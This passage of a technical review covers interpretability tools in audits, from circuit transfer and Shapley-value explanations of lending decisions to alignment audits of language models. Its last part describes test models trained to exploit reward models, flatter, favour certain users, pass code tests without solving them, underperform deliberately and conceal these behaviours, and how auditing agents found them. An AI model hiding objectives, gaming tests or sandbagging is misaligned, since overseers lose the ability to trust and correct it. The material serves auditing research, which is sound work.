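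To decide whether a circuit transfers to another variant, they compare its faithfulness with that of the circuit found on that variant, using the same 200 test prompts. Because scores on 200 prompts are noisy, they estimate a noise floor for each variant. They draw two bootstrap samples of the test prompts, compute one circuit's faithfulness on each and record the difference. They repeat this 2,000 times and set the floor at the difference that only 5 percent of repetitions exceed. A transfer fails if the transferred circuit scores lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, but one variant's floor reached 21.9.

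| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Sums | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest failures involved entity binding in Qwen2.5 7B, with eight objects in eight boxes. On questions about the last object, the circuit found on those questions had a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first object had 0.27. According to the paper's text, the first-object circuit dropped from 0.93, but in the full results it scored 0.80 on its own questions. The last-object circuit did transfer to questions about the first object, so an auditor who tested only those questions would have seen no sign of the problem.

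The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence of distinct mechanisms. Replacing names with letters in IOI produced such a pair in all three models. The 86 pairs in which only one circuit transfers are harder to interpret, because the other circuit may simply be worse. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on passive IOI sentences scored only 0.52 on its own prompts, while a circuit found on active sentences scored 0.85 on them. The passive circuit's failure on active sentences may therefore be weak evidence of a different mechanism.

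The noise floor also leaves out variation from circuit discovery. It resamples the test prompts but keeps the circuit fixed, although a new set of discovery prompts would produce a somewhat different circuit. Rai and colleagues found that circuits from two separate halves of one variant's prompts had an overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. Most differences in connections between variants are therefore hardly larger than the differences within a variant. Only the seven pairs without any transfer, at 0.45, differ clearly more. Each half has fewer prompts than a full set, so the overlap for two full sets would probably be a little higher than 0.58.

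### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues address this by dividing the prompts into groups before step 4 and finding a circuit for each group. For each prompt, they score every connection and mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 percent of the total score. They then compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt and cluster the prompts by similarity. The method doesn't require labels for which variant each prompt came from.

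When a dataset mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In the seven pairs of variants without any transfer, 100 percent of the IOI prompts and 87 to 99 percent of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with the 50 percent that random grouping would give. The clusters' circuits clearly separated the two variants in four of these seven pairs, a modest advantage over circuits from random groups, which showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

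The researchers also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants in these tests, because the automatic choice split the data too finely. An auditor with unlabelled deployment prompts would not know that number. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, and it is still unclear how to assign a new prompt to one. Even so, the usual search already produces per-prompt scores, so an auditor could ask a developer to keep them instead of publishing only the average.

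### A circuit that seemed to carry over

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small. The circuit is supposed to find all the names, discard any that occur twice and give the one that remains. This method should fail when both names occur twice, as they do when the researchers insert "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to", but GPT-2 small still prefers the right name about 89 percent of the time.

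| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Original circuit | Ratio | Extended circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | – | – |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 1.621 | 0.765 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.974 | 0.794 |

The original circuit does better than the full model on the new prompts, but this is a side effect of the test rather than evidence of good generalisation. In the full model, the components that detect repeated names receive information from every name, but the test disables all paths to them except those from the second mention of the wrong name. The isolated circuit therefore always suppresses the wrong name, while the full model has to choose between two repeated names. The ratio of 2.586 means that the circuit describes the model poorly on these prompts.

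Nainani and colleagues then looked for a circuit for each new format. Both new circuits kept all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original and added 10 or 20 connections from the extra mentions, so the original connections make up 92 and 85 percent of them. But the search started from the old circuit and added to it, so this overlap is expected. Stronger evidence comes from separate tests of the model's other attention heads. None had a large enough effect to join the heads that output the name. The components seem to keep their roles, at least in one small model when the sentence gains a few words.

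### What counts as the same circuit

Much of the disagreement between these papers comes from differences in what they compare. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compares circuits by their components. It repeated the search with three random seeds for each of twelve combinations of model and task.

| What has to match | Prompts or searches compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Three seeds (*CircuitKIT*) | Overlap of 0.80–0.92 |
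| Connections, extending the old circuit | One to three mentions of a name (Nainani and colleagues) | Overlap of 0.85–0.92 |
| Connections, searching afresh | Two halves of one variant (Rai and colleagues) | Overlap of 0.58 |
| Connections, searching afresh | Different variants (Rai and colleagues) | Median overlap of 0.45–0.55 |
| Behaviour | Different variants (Rai and colleagues) | 43 of 136 pairs transfer both ways |

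Two circuits can use the same components but connect them differently, so overlap tends to be higher for components than for connections. The figures of 0.92 and 0.55 are also consistent with each other. A fresh search reached only 0.58 even on the same kind of prompt, so there is no reason to expect it to reach 0.92 on a new format.

The papers also define successful transfer differently. Rai and colleagues count a failure only when a circuit found on other prompts scores too low. For Nainani and colleagues, the ideal score is 1, and a score far above it is also a failure. Their original circuit scores higher than the extended circuits on the new prompts, so it would pass the first test, but it fails the second. Rai and colleagues counted the entity-binding circuit for eight objects in Qwen2.5 7B as transferring to prompts with two, where its faithfulness was 1.98, although the circuit for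 two objects failed on prompts with eight. An auditor who wants to know whether a circuit describes the model should measure how far its faithfulness is from 1 in either direction.

Even a fixed circuit's score depends on the test. In *CircuitKIT*'s results, all twelve circuits scored at least 0.91 when the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with those from other prompts, but between 0.24 and 1.00 when they set those activations to zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar problem in the search for circuits. If a computation needs every part of a chain, corrupting any part breaks it, so a search that corrupts parts finds the whole chain. A search that restores one part at a time in a corrupted run finds only the last part, because restoring an earlier one doesn't recover the output.

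Circuits with different connections may also do the same thing. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrasting ones. On one task, using general web text as the contrast reduced the overlap in connections to 0.07. Yet the steering vectors built from the circuits had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 and similar effects on the model's behaviour. On a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, the method found nothing useful when the contrasting prompts lacked the multiple-choice format.

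Definitions don't fully explain why the results differ. Wu and colleagues used one method and one measure, and found almost no overlap between two groups of templates. In each of Rai and colleagues' seven pairs, neither circuit could substitute for the other. Nainani and colleagues' two variants only add sentences to a familiar prompt, which is a much smaller change than replacing names with letters. The results are compatible if a circuit keeps working after small format changes but sometimes fails after larger ones.

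The definition an auditor needs depends on the developer's claim. If a developer says that disabling certain components stops a behaviour, the auditor should disable them on deployment prompts and check whether the behaviour stops, regardless of how much the connections overlap. If a monitor reads particular components, those components have to stay the same across prompts.

### Causal features as predictors

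Circuits depend on their prompts, but causal evidence could carry over to new prompts better than the correlations that probes use. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this by predicting whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. They used five tasks and changed each in two ways, for example by translating the names in IOI or adding typos.

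Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, requires a known algorithm for the task and the place where the model stores an intermediate result. In IOI, that result is whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers find the place by training on ordinary prompts, then copy the activation there from a new prompt into several old prompts that the model answered correctly. If the new prompt's answer was its first name, each old prompt should now produce its own first name. The score is the share of old prompts that do so, and a high score predicts a correct answer to the new prompt.

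The table gives AUCs under one shift per task. The confidence column uses the best of four confidence measures computed from the model's output probabilities.

| Task and shift | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal location | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
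| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten shifts. The two probe columns give a fairer test of causal evidence, because only the location of the activations differs. On ordinary prompts, the average AUC was 0.88 for the last-token probes and 0.90 for the causal-location probes. Across the ten shifts, these averages fell to 0.71 and 0.78. So the causal features generalized better, but they also lost accuracy. Their whole advantage came from the price, IOI and fact-recall tasks. On the other two tasks, the probes scored almost the same, apparently because the last token was already the causal location.

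Some activations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that, among locations with equally strong causal effects, researchers choose the one that best predicts the model's behaviour.

A correct prediction also doesn't show that an explanation still holds. A low score can correctly predict a wrong answer because the usual mechanism has stopped working. An auditor could use such a score as a warning that a prompt lies outside a circuit's scope. But the method depends on knowing the algorithm, and for the exam questions, which range from algebra to international law, the researchers knew only the mechanism for choosing among lettered options. On ordinary exam prompts, the model's confidence predicted correctness slightly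 better than counterfactual simulation did, with an AUC of 0.810 against 0.785.

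## Explanations of single decisions in audits

Probes and circuits describe a model's internals, which an auditor of a lending or hiring system often can't inspect. The auditor may instead get a list of decisions with a reason for each, such as that an applicant's debts counted against her. Each reason is a local explanation, but it can depend on a dataset as much as a neuron's label does.

### Dividing the credit for a decision

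*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the input features. The winnings are the difference between the model's score for one applicant and its average score on some *reference data*, which papers often call background data. A model can't run with a feature missing, so researchers fill the gaps from the reference data. For a set S of features, they compute

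v(S) = average over z in the reference data of f(x_S, z_rest)

The model f receives the applicant's values, x, for the features in S and a reference person's values, z, for the rest. A feature's credit is the average rise in v when that feature is added to S, taken over every possible order of adding the features. The credits add up to the applicant's score minus the average reference score. SHAP, one of the methods in the bail experiment described earlier, usually approximates these credits by sampling.

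In a linear model, adding feature j replaces z_j with x_j and changes nothing else. The rise is therefore the same in every order, and the credit is

φ_j = w_j (x_j − mean of z_j)

Suppose income has weight 2 and the applicant's income is 50. If the reference mean is 40, income gets a credit of 2 × (50 − 40) = +20. If the reference mean is 60, it gets −20. The model, the score and the decision are the same in both cases, but the first credit explains how the applicant differs from people who earn 40 on average, and the second how she differs from people who earn 60.

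When features interact, the reference data also affect how the features share the credit. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a model that recommends hiring a furniture mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. In their reference data, 90 percent of people are men, 50 percent are good lifters, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the values of v are 0.5 with neither feature known, 0.5 with only sex, 0.9 with only lifting and 1 with both. The credits are

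- sex: ½ [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.05
- lifting: ½ [(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.45

The model treats its two requirements identically, but the explanation gives sex only a ninth of the credit it gives lifting, because most people in the reference data are men. An auditor looking for discrimination could easily underestimate it. If all four combinations of the two features were equally common in the reference data, each feature would get a credit of 0.375.

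Some versions of the method fill gaps only from reference people who match the applicant on the known features, which can give credit to a feature the model ignores. For example, if a model hires all men and no women, lifting and sex get 0.05 each, because knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man. An auditor therefore needs to know which version a developer used.

### Choosing the comparison

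*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on research that found people explain events to each other by answering questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?". The reference data supply the Q. Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a model that predicts loan defaults. It gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, high enough to be rejected. The average score was 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for accepted ones.

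| Feature | Credit, compared with all applicants | Credit, compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Someone who saw only the first comparison would think that debt, credit score and income had no effect on the decision. The second comparison is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what separates her from successful applicants. Neither is wrong, so a developer who reports credits should also report the reference data.

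*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data hardly matters when the candidate datasets have the same distribution, but does matter when one has shifted substantially. This is reasonable for whole distributions, but the SHAP software often uses a sample of only 100 reference rows. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same decisions five times with fresh samples of that size. For one neural network on a credit dataset of 45,000 people, the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between two runs. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people, the usual top feature ranked first in 96 to 97 percent of runs. The researchers could not hold every other source of randomness fixed, so the reference rows may not explain all the variation.

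Replacing the reference data with a few cluster centres made the runs agree more. But on the credit data, the top three features in most of the resulting explanations clearly differed from those in explanations that used all the training data. Reruns can therefore agree because they all make the same unintended comparison.

Auditors can measure the sampling noise with a confidence interval. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the interval for the hour of day's credit ran from −36 to 15 with 100 reference rows, and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set. Even that small average was misleading, because the hour's positive and negative credits mostly cancelled. The hour had the largest credit, ignoring sign, in over 60 percent of comparisons with single reference rows.

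### Averaging over many decisions

Developers often average the credits from many decisions and present the average as a global explanation. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) defines "global Shapley values" as averages over two datasets, the people whose decisions need explaining and the reference people. These values add up to the difference between the model's average scores on the two datasets, so they are dataset-level in this report's terms. In a linear model, each value is a feature's weight times the difference between that feature's means in the two datasets. If the same dataset serves both purposes, every value is zero.

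To avoid this cancellation, researchers usually average the sizes of the credits and ignore their signs. The result still depends on the dataset. With a weight of 2 and a reference mean of 40, applicants who earn 30 and 50 have credits of −20 and +20, so the average size is 20. At a branch where applicants earn 39 and 41, the average size is 2. Income looks a tenth as important there, although its weight is the same. If a new applicant at that branch earns 90, income gets a credit of 100.

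An average of exactly zero doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature either. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a two-feature model whose data lie on a ring. The first feature's Shapley value is zero everywhere on the ring, yet the model's output there depends on that feature. This can happen because filling in missing features creates combinations off the ring, where the model's outputs can cancel the feature's effect.

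Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the credits, so that the explained inputs include such combinations. They prove that if a feature's average credit is then small, dropping the feature changes the output little. This guarantee covers new combinations of the values in the original dataset, but it doesn't cover an income higher than any in the data.

Plotting the credits instead of averaging them can also mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart-disease model in which the credit for age rises from younger to older patients, although making one particular patient older lowers her predicted risk. The plot omits her other credits, which also change with her age. It shows the effect of age reliably only if the model is additive, meaning it sums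 a separate function of each feature.

### Checking explanations against decisions

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many cases an outside auditor needs in order to check whether a company's explanations are accurate. The company supplies its decisions and explanations for n people drawn at random. The auditor can't see the model or choose the people. Each explanation consists of a region R_x around person x and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there, such as "applicants under 30 with savings below 1,000 are refused". The auditor looks for other people in the region and checks whether the model's decisions about them match the rule.

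An explanation fails if its rule is wrong for at least a share γ of the people in its region, and the auditor wants to estimate how many explanations fail. The difficulty depends on *locality*, the smallest probability that any explanation's region contains a randomly drawn person:

λ = min over x of P(x′ is in R_x)

A small λ means narrow explanations. If λ is 0.01, about ten people in a sample of 1,000 will fall in the narrowest region. If λ is one in a million, the only person from the sample in that region will almost always be the one whose decision is being explained, so any rule that gets that decision right looks consistent.

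Let ε₁ be the relative error the auditor accepts in the threshold γ, ε₂ the error accepted in the estimated share of failures, and ε the larger of the two. The lower bound states that every auditing method has some model and set of explanations on which it is wrong at least a third of the time if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The upper bound states that one method always succeeds, with high probability, given about

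n = 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

people, ignoring constants and logarithms. For small errors, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With λ = 0.01 and γ, ε₁ and ε₂ all at 0.1, the upper bound is about a million people, so even fairly broad explanations can take a lot of data to check.

Seeing a few people in each of many regions does not always add up to good evidence. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct cases in which seeing fewer than a certain number of people in a region reveals nothing about whether that region's explanation fails.

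Regions easily become tiny when there are many features. If a region covers the middle half of applicants on each of 20 independent features, it contains 0.5²⁰ of them, or about one in a million. Widening the region can make the rule wrong. Suppose the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. Any linear rule for a ball around a point on the outer sphere is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, unless the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, which is less than one in a billion when d is 20.

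The number of features matters less if an explanation restricts only a few of them. A region that covers the middle half on each of three of the 20 features contains one applicant in eight. *Anchors*, sets of conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same decision, often restrict only a few features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchors on tables with few features.

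The theorems don't cover Shapley values, which specify neither a region nor a rule. This makes Shapley values harder to check, because the credits assigned to one applicant's features imply nothing definite about anyone else's decision. The auditor can check little more than whether the credits add up to the correct total.

The lower bound is for the worst case, so a real company's explanations may be easier to check. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing the check is not enough, since accurate explanations can still mislead in other ways. They conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations by pooling their cases, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

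### One query for a linear model

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) reports a much more encouraging result on the narrower question of whether a model uses a particular feature. The auditor sends an input, and the company returns the decision with a *counterfactual explanation*, the closest input that gets the opposite decision. For a linear classifier, the shortest path to the decision boundary runs in the direction of the weights, so the auditor can work out the relative sizes of the weights from the counterfactual.

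Suppose a bank approves a loan if 2 × income − debt is at least 100, and ignores the applicant's postcode. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 scores 80. The closest approved applicant has an income of 58 and a debt of 16, which gives 2 × 58 − 16 = 100. Income rose by 8 and debt fell by 4, in proportion to their weights of 2 and −1. The postcode didn't change, so its weight is zero. A linear model has the same weights for every applicant, so in this special case one query gives a global explanation as well as a local one.

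The two papers assume very different conditions:

| | Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any classifier | A linear classifier, and the auditor knows it |
| Company | May give false explanations | Answers truthfully |
| Inputs | Random people | The auditor chooses them |
| Explanation | A rule for a region | The exact closest counterfactual |
| Question | How many explanations are inaccurate? | Does the model use this feature? |

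If the bank returned a nearby approved input instead of the closest one, it might tell the applicant to raise her income by 10 and leave her debt alone, since 2 × 60 − 20 is also 100. This advice is simpler, but an auditor would wrongly conclude from it that the model ignores debt. Exact counterfactuals may also be impractical to compute for other models. The survey *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that the difficulty varies greatly with the type of model.

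When an auditor gets anchors instead of counterfactuals, the worst-case number of queries needed to audit a linear model grows with the number of features and is about the same as without explanations. Typical anchors did better in experiments by Yadav and colleagues, cutting the number of queries by more than half on census data.

For decision trees, the company returns the path of conditions that led to each decision. In the worst case, the auditor needs about as many queries as the tree has nodes. On three datasets, with trees of 119 to 4,196 nodes, the auditor needed between 2 and 54 queries on average.

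The usefulness of explanations in an audit depends most on whether the company is truthful. If it answers every query from a model other than the one it uses for decisions, the auditor cannot detect this with any choice of queries. If only the explanations may be false, the auditor can check them, but this takes more work than testing the model without them. Estimating an anchor's accuracy to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,000 samples. The auditor could instead take random inputs, change only the suspect feature and see whether the decision changes. About 300 such pairs are enough to detect, with 95 percent probability, a feature that changes the decision in 1 percent of cases. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend this direct test if the company is likely to lie. The test works for any type of model, but its result applies only to the dataset tested, since a feature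 that affects 1 percent of one bank's applicants may affect many more at another.

### Stating where an explanation holds

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) examines how much an auditor has to know about a model beforehand. The paper calls an explanation *informative* if it reduces the complexity of the set of models the auditor still considers possible. It measures complexity by how well models in the set can fit random labels. Shapley values are informative for decision trees of limited depth, provided the measure uses enough random labels, but not for trees that can be arbitrarily deep.

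The same is true of additive models built from arbitrarily deep trees, even though Shapley values describe additive models exactly. The Shapley values give the contribution of this applicant's income relative to the reference average, but an income one unit higher could contribute any amount. In a linear model, the contribution can't change arbitrarily with income, which is why one query was enough in *XAudit*.

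Günther and colleagues conclude that an auditor learns nothing tangible from explanations of single decisions unless the developer also shows that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. This may be too pessimistic, because models trained on real data are probably much smoother than the most irregular tree in the class. But the auditor would still need separate evidence of that smoothness, because the explanation doesn't provide any.

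The *explanation cards* in their 2026 paper supply some of that evidence by stating an explanation's scope. One card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to save 100 marks. According to the card, this advice stays valid if she saves more, but not if she opens a checking account. The same reason and advice also apply to similar applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings. An auditor can look for such applicants or query the model about invented ones. But the company writes the card, so an auditor with only random cases is still limited by the bounds on checking narrow regions. Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help companies meet the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act, which apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027.

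New information about the same person can also overturn an explanation. A bank might approve a loan because of stable income and low debt, refuse it after learning of a recent default, and approve it again once someone guarantees the loan. Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, studies the smallest set of facts that settles a decision regardless of what else is disclosed. Finding this set is extremely hard in the worst case. In tests on credit, income and medical data, two to four facts were enough, but the models had only 6 to 12 yes-or-no features.

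Other recent work deals with companies or models that have reasons to leave something out of an explanation. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that leaving out a factor can be advantageous when auditors can make only a few checks and choose them based on the explanation. Making a small share of the checks regardless of what the explanation reports removes this incentive without requiring more checks. *ExpProof* (2025) lets a company prove cryptographically that it computed an explanation correctly from a confidential model, but a correctly computed explanation can still hide the model's bias. Laberge and colleagues showed that a company under audit can make attributions misleading by choosing its own reference data, so the auditor should choose them.

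Even honestly computed credits may not identify the decisions an auditor cares about. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found in its tests that the size of the credits alone did not identify the decisions that had been changed. Its audit method instead changes the features that can stand in for a protected trait, such as sex or race, and measures the effect on the decision. An auditor who can query the model can test any single decision this way without choosing reference data, though the altered applicant should still be plausible.

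## Interpretability tools in audits of language models

Auditors who work with an AI developer can sometimes read a language model's activations as well as its outputs, whereas outside auditors of a lending system may see only its decisions. In an *alignment audit*, they look for undesired behaviour that questioning the model does not reveal. Nobody knows in advance what hidden behaviours a commercial model might have, so researchers try out auditing tools on *test models* (usually called "model organisms" in papers), in which they have planted a behaviour. A tool's success rate is an average over the test models, so it can depend on how researchers made them, much as a neuron's label depends on the labelling dataset.

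### A game with human auditors

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the automated judge that scores answers during training. They then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* recounts that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The successful teams used SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the model's training data. The fourth team had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data.

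SAEs therefore contributed to successful audits, but the game can't show how much they added, because the same teams could also search the training data, which included documents about the behaviour. The game is also hard to repeat, since players who know the answer can't play again.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the same audit many times. Its 56 test models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most replies. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, need a particular context to appear.

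The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant demonstrates the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests that revealed the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess. The milder method used replies with the confession edited out, and the stricter one, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions.

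The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It worked until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess matched. The researchers compared 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and twelve that each added a tool. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

Chat alone succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs and the best tool in 58.0 percent. That tool has a second language model write many varied pieces of text for the test model to continue. It is a *black-box* tool, meaning that it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. *White-box* tools read or change activations, and *AuditBench* tested five:

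- an SAE, which lists the most active latents with their labels
- the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation to see which tokens it favours
- an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe activations in words
- two kinds of *steering*, which add a vector to the activations, in one case to make the model more honest and in the other to make it more likely to confess

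The scoring is generous, since the agent can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a model without one. The agent did follow false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate with steering was only 22.3 percent.

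### How the test models were trained

White-box tools helped on only one of the four classes of test model.

| Planted with | Training against confession | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | Fell by 3.8 points |

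The classes are equally large, so these changes nearly cancel out. Over all 56 models, the average effect of the five tools was less than half a percentage point. Honesty steering accounts for much of this low average. The published figures imply that the other four tools averaged about 51 percent on the class in the first row and outperformed chat alone by about 3 points over all the models.

The success rate of the best black-box tool depended even more on the training. The tool succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two document-trained classes. Its overall rate was 58.0 percent, which implies an average of about 31 percent on the demonstration-trained models. *AuditBench* notes that continuing a piece of text is close to the format of the synthetic documents. An auditor who expected the tool to find about 58 percent of hidden behaviours in a commercial model would be assuming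 that the model resembles an even mixture of these classes, and there is no evidence for that.

The researchers' tuning of the tools may also have improved results on some classes. They chose settings, such as the filters on the SAE's output, using 12 of the 28 models with the milder training, and the final results include those 12. They used no KTO models for tuning. Some of the gain in the first row of the table could therefore come from fitting the tools to those 12 models. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because half of the 12 were demonstration-trained, and white-box tools made almost no difference on that class.

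One of the 12 models is also the main example of an SAE helping. This model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with the SAE, and 14 of 16 with the activation oracle. In the SAE runs, active latents labelled as being about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. The SAE gave little benefit on any of the four classes as a whole.

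### Readings from 50 generic prompts

The agent could write its own prompts when it chatted with a model or steered it, but not when it used the SAE, the logit lens or the activation oracle. Those three tools always returned readings from the same 50 prompts, which were generic questions for investigating any model.

This may explain why no white-box tool helped to find the model that favours Anthropic researchers. That model behaves normally with everyone else. If none of the 50 prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the activations may not have reflected the behaviour. A black-box tool that has the model write users' messages revealed the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

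This explanation is an inference, since *AuditBench* does not report running the tools on prompts chosen to suit each behaviour, and it is probably incomplete. The scepticism about regulation also depends on context, yet the generic prompts gave useful readings for it. Models trained on documents about themselves may represent the planted behaviour whenever someone asks them about themselves. Steering didn't reveal the favouritism either, although it works on any prompt the agent writes. Letting the agent choose the inputs for all five tools, on the same 56 models, would show how much the fixed prompts matter.

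The SAE may also have lacked latents for some of the planted behaviours, because its dictionary was made for the original Llama model. The web-text SAE similarly lacked latents for refusal.

An audit can fail even when the readings contain the evidence. One test model writes code that passes particular test cases without solving the problem. The SAE showed active latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent, and a more capable agent might learn more from the same readings.

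Black-box tools don't always have the advantage. In another auditing game from 2025, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Making test models more realistic

Narrow training can damage a model in ways that affect an audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that a test model should show the planted behaviour, keep the original model's abilities, and have output and activations that look natural.

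In one test of natural reasoning, a language model tries to tell the test model's written reasoning from the original model's. If it is right only half the time, the two are indistinguishable. A second test averages the difference between the two models' activations over 10,000 web passages and decodes the result into words. If many of the words relate to the planted behaviour, finding that behaviour is unrealistically easy with white-box tools.

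They applied these measures to 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. The models' chat quality was 86 percent of the original model's, and their natural reasoning score was 47 percent. Retraining them with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, restored much of the lost quality. Of nine tools, the logit lens had gains most clearly linked to this recovery. It gained most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had improved most, and the changes in quality explained a further 25 percent of the variation in its gains.

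Wang and colleagues also built their own test models from Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three biases in answering medical questions: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The bias appeared reliably enough to audit in 163 models. The table gives rank correlations between a test model's quality and how much a method revealed about the planted behaviour. The *Jacobian lens* is a relative of the logit lens that also estimates how later layers transform an activation.

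| Test models | Measure of quality | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 small models with harmless quirks | General knowledge | Logit lens | +0.76 |
| 19 small models with harmless quirks | Chat quality | Logit lens | +0.61 |
| 19 small models with harmless quirks | Natural reasoning | Logit lens | +0.58 |
| Medical models, gender bias | Chat quality | Jacobian lens | −0.40 |
| Medical models, race bias | Medical accuracy | Jacobian lens | +0.49 |
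| Medical models, race bias | Medical accuracy | Reading the written reasoning | +0.34 |

Better chat quality correlated with more informative readings for the harmless quirks but less informative readings for the gender bias. An auditor therefore can't assume that a tool will work better or worse on a healthy commercial model than on a damaged test model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations don't establish a cause. A training method could separately affect a model's quality and the visibility of its bias.

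Their audits avoided the problem of generic prompts. The auditor, an open model from Google, was given ten answers affected by the bias, along with the white-box readings for those answers. The researchers had also relabelled the SAE's latents on hospital records, using the method of Paulo and colleagues, so the labels described what the latents respond to in clinical text. White-box tools still gave mixed results. The SAE, the Jacobian lens and honesty steering helped to find the race bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. The success of audits without any white-box tool correlated strongly with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (0.79).

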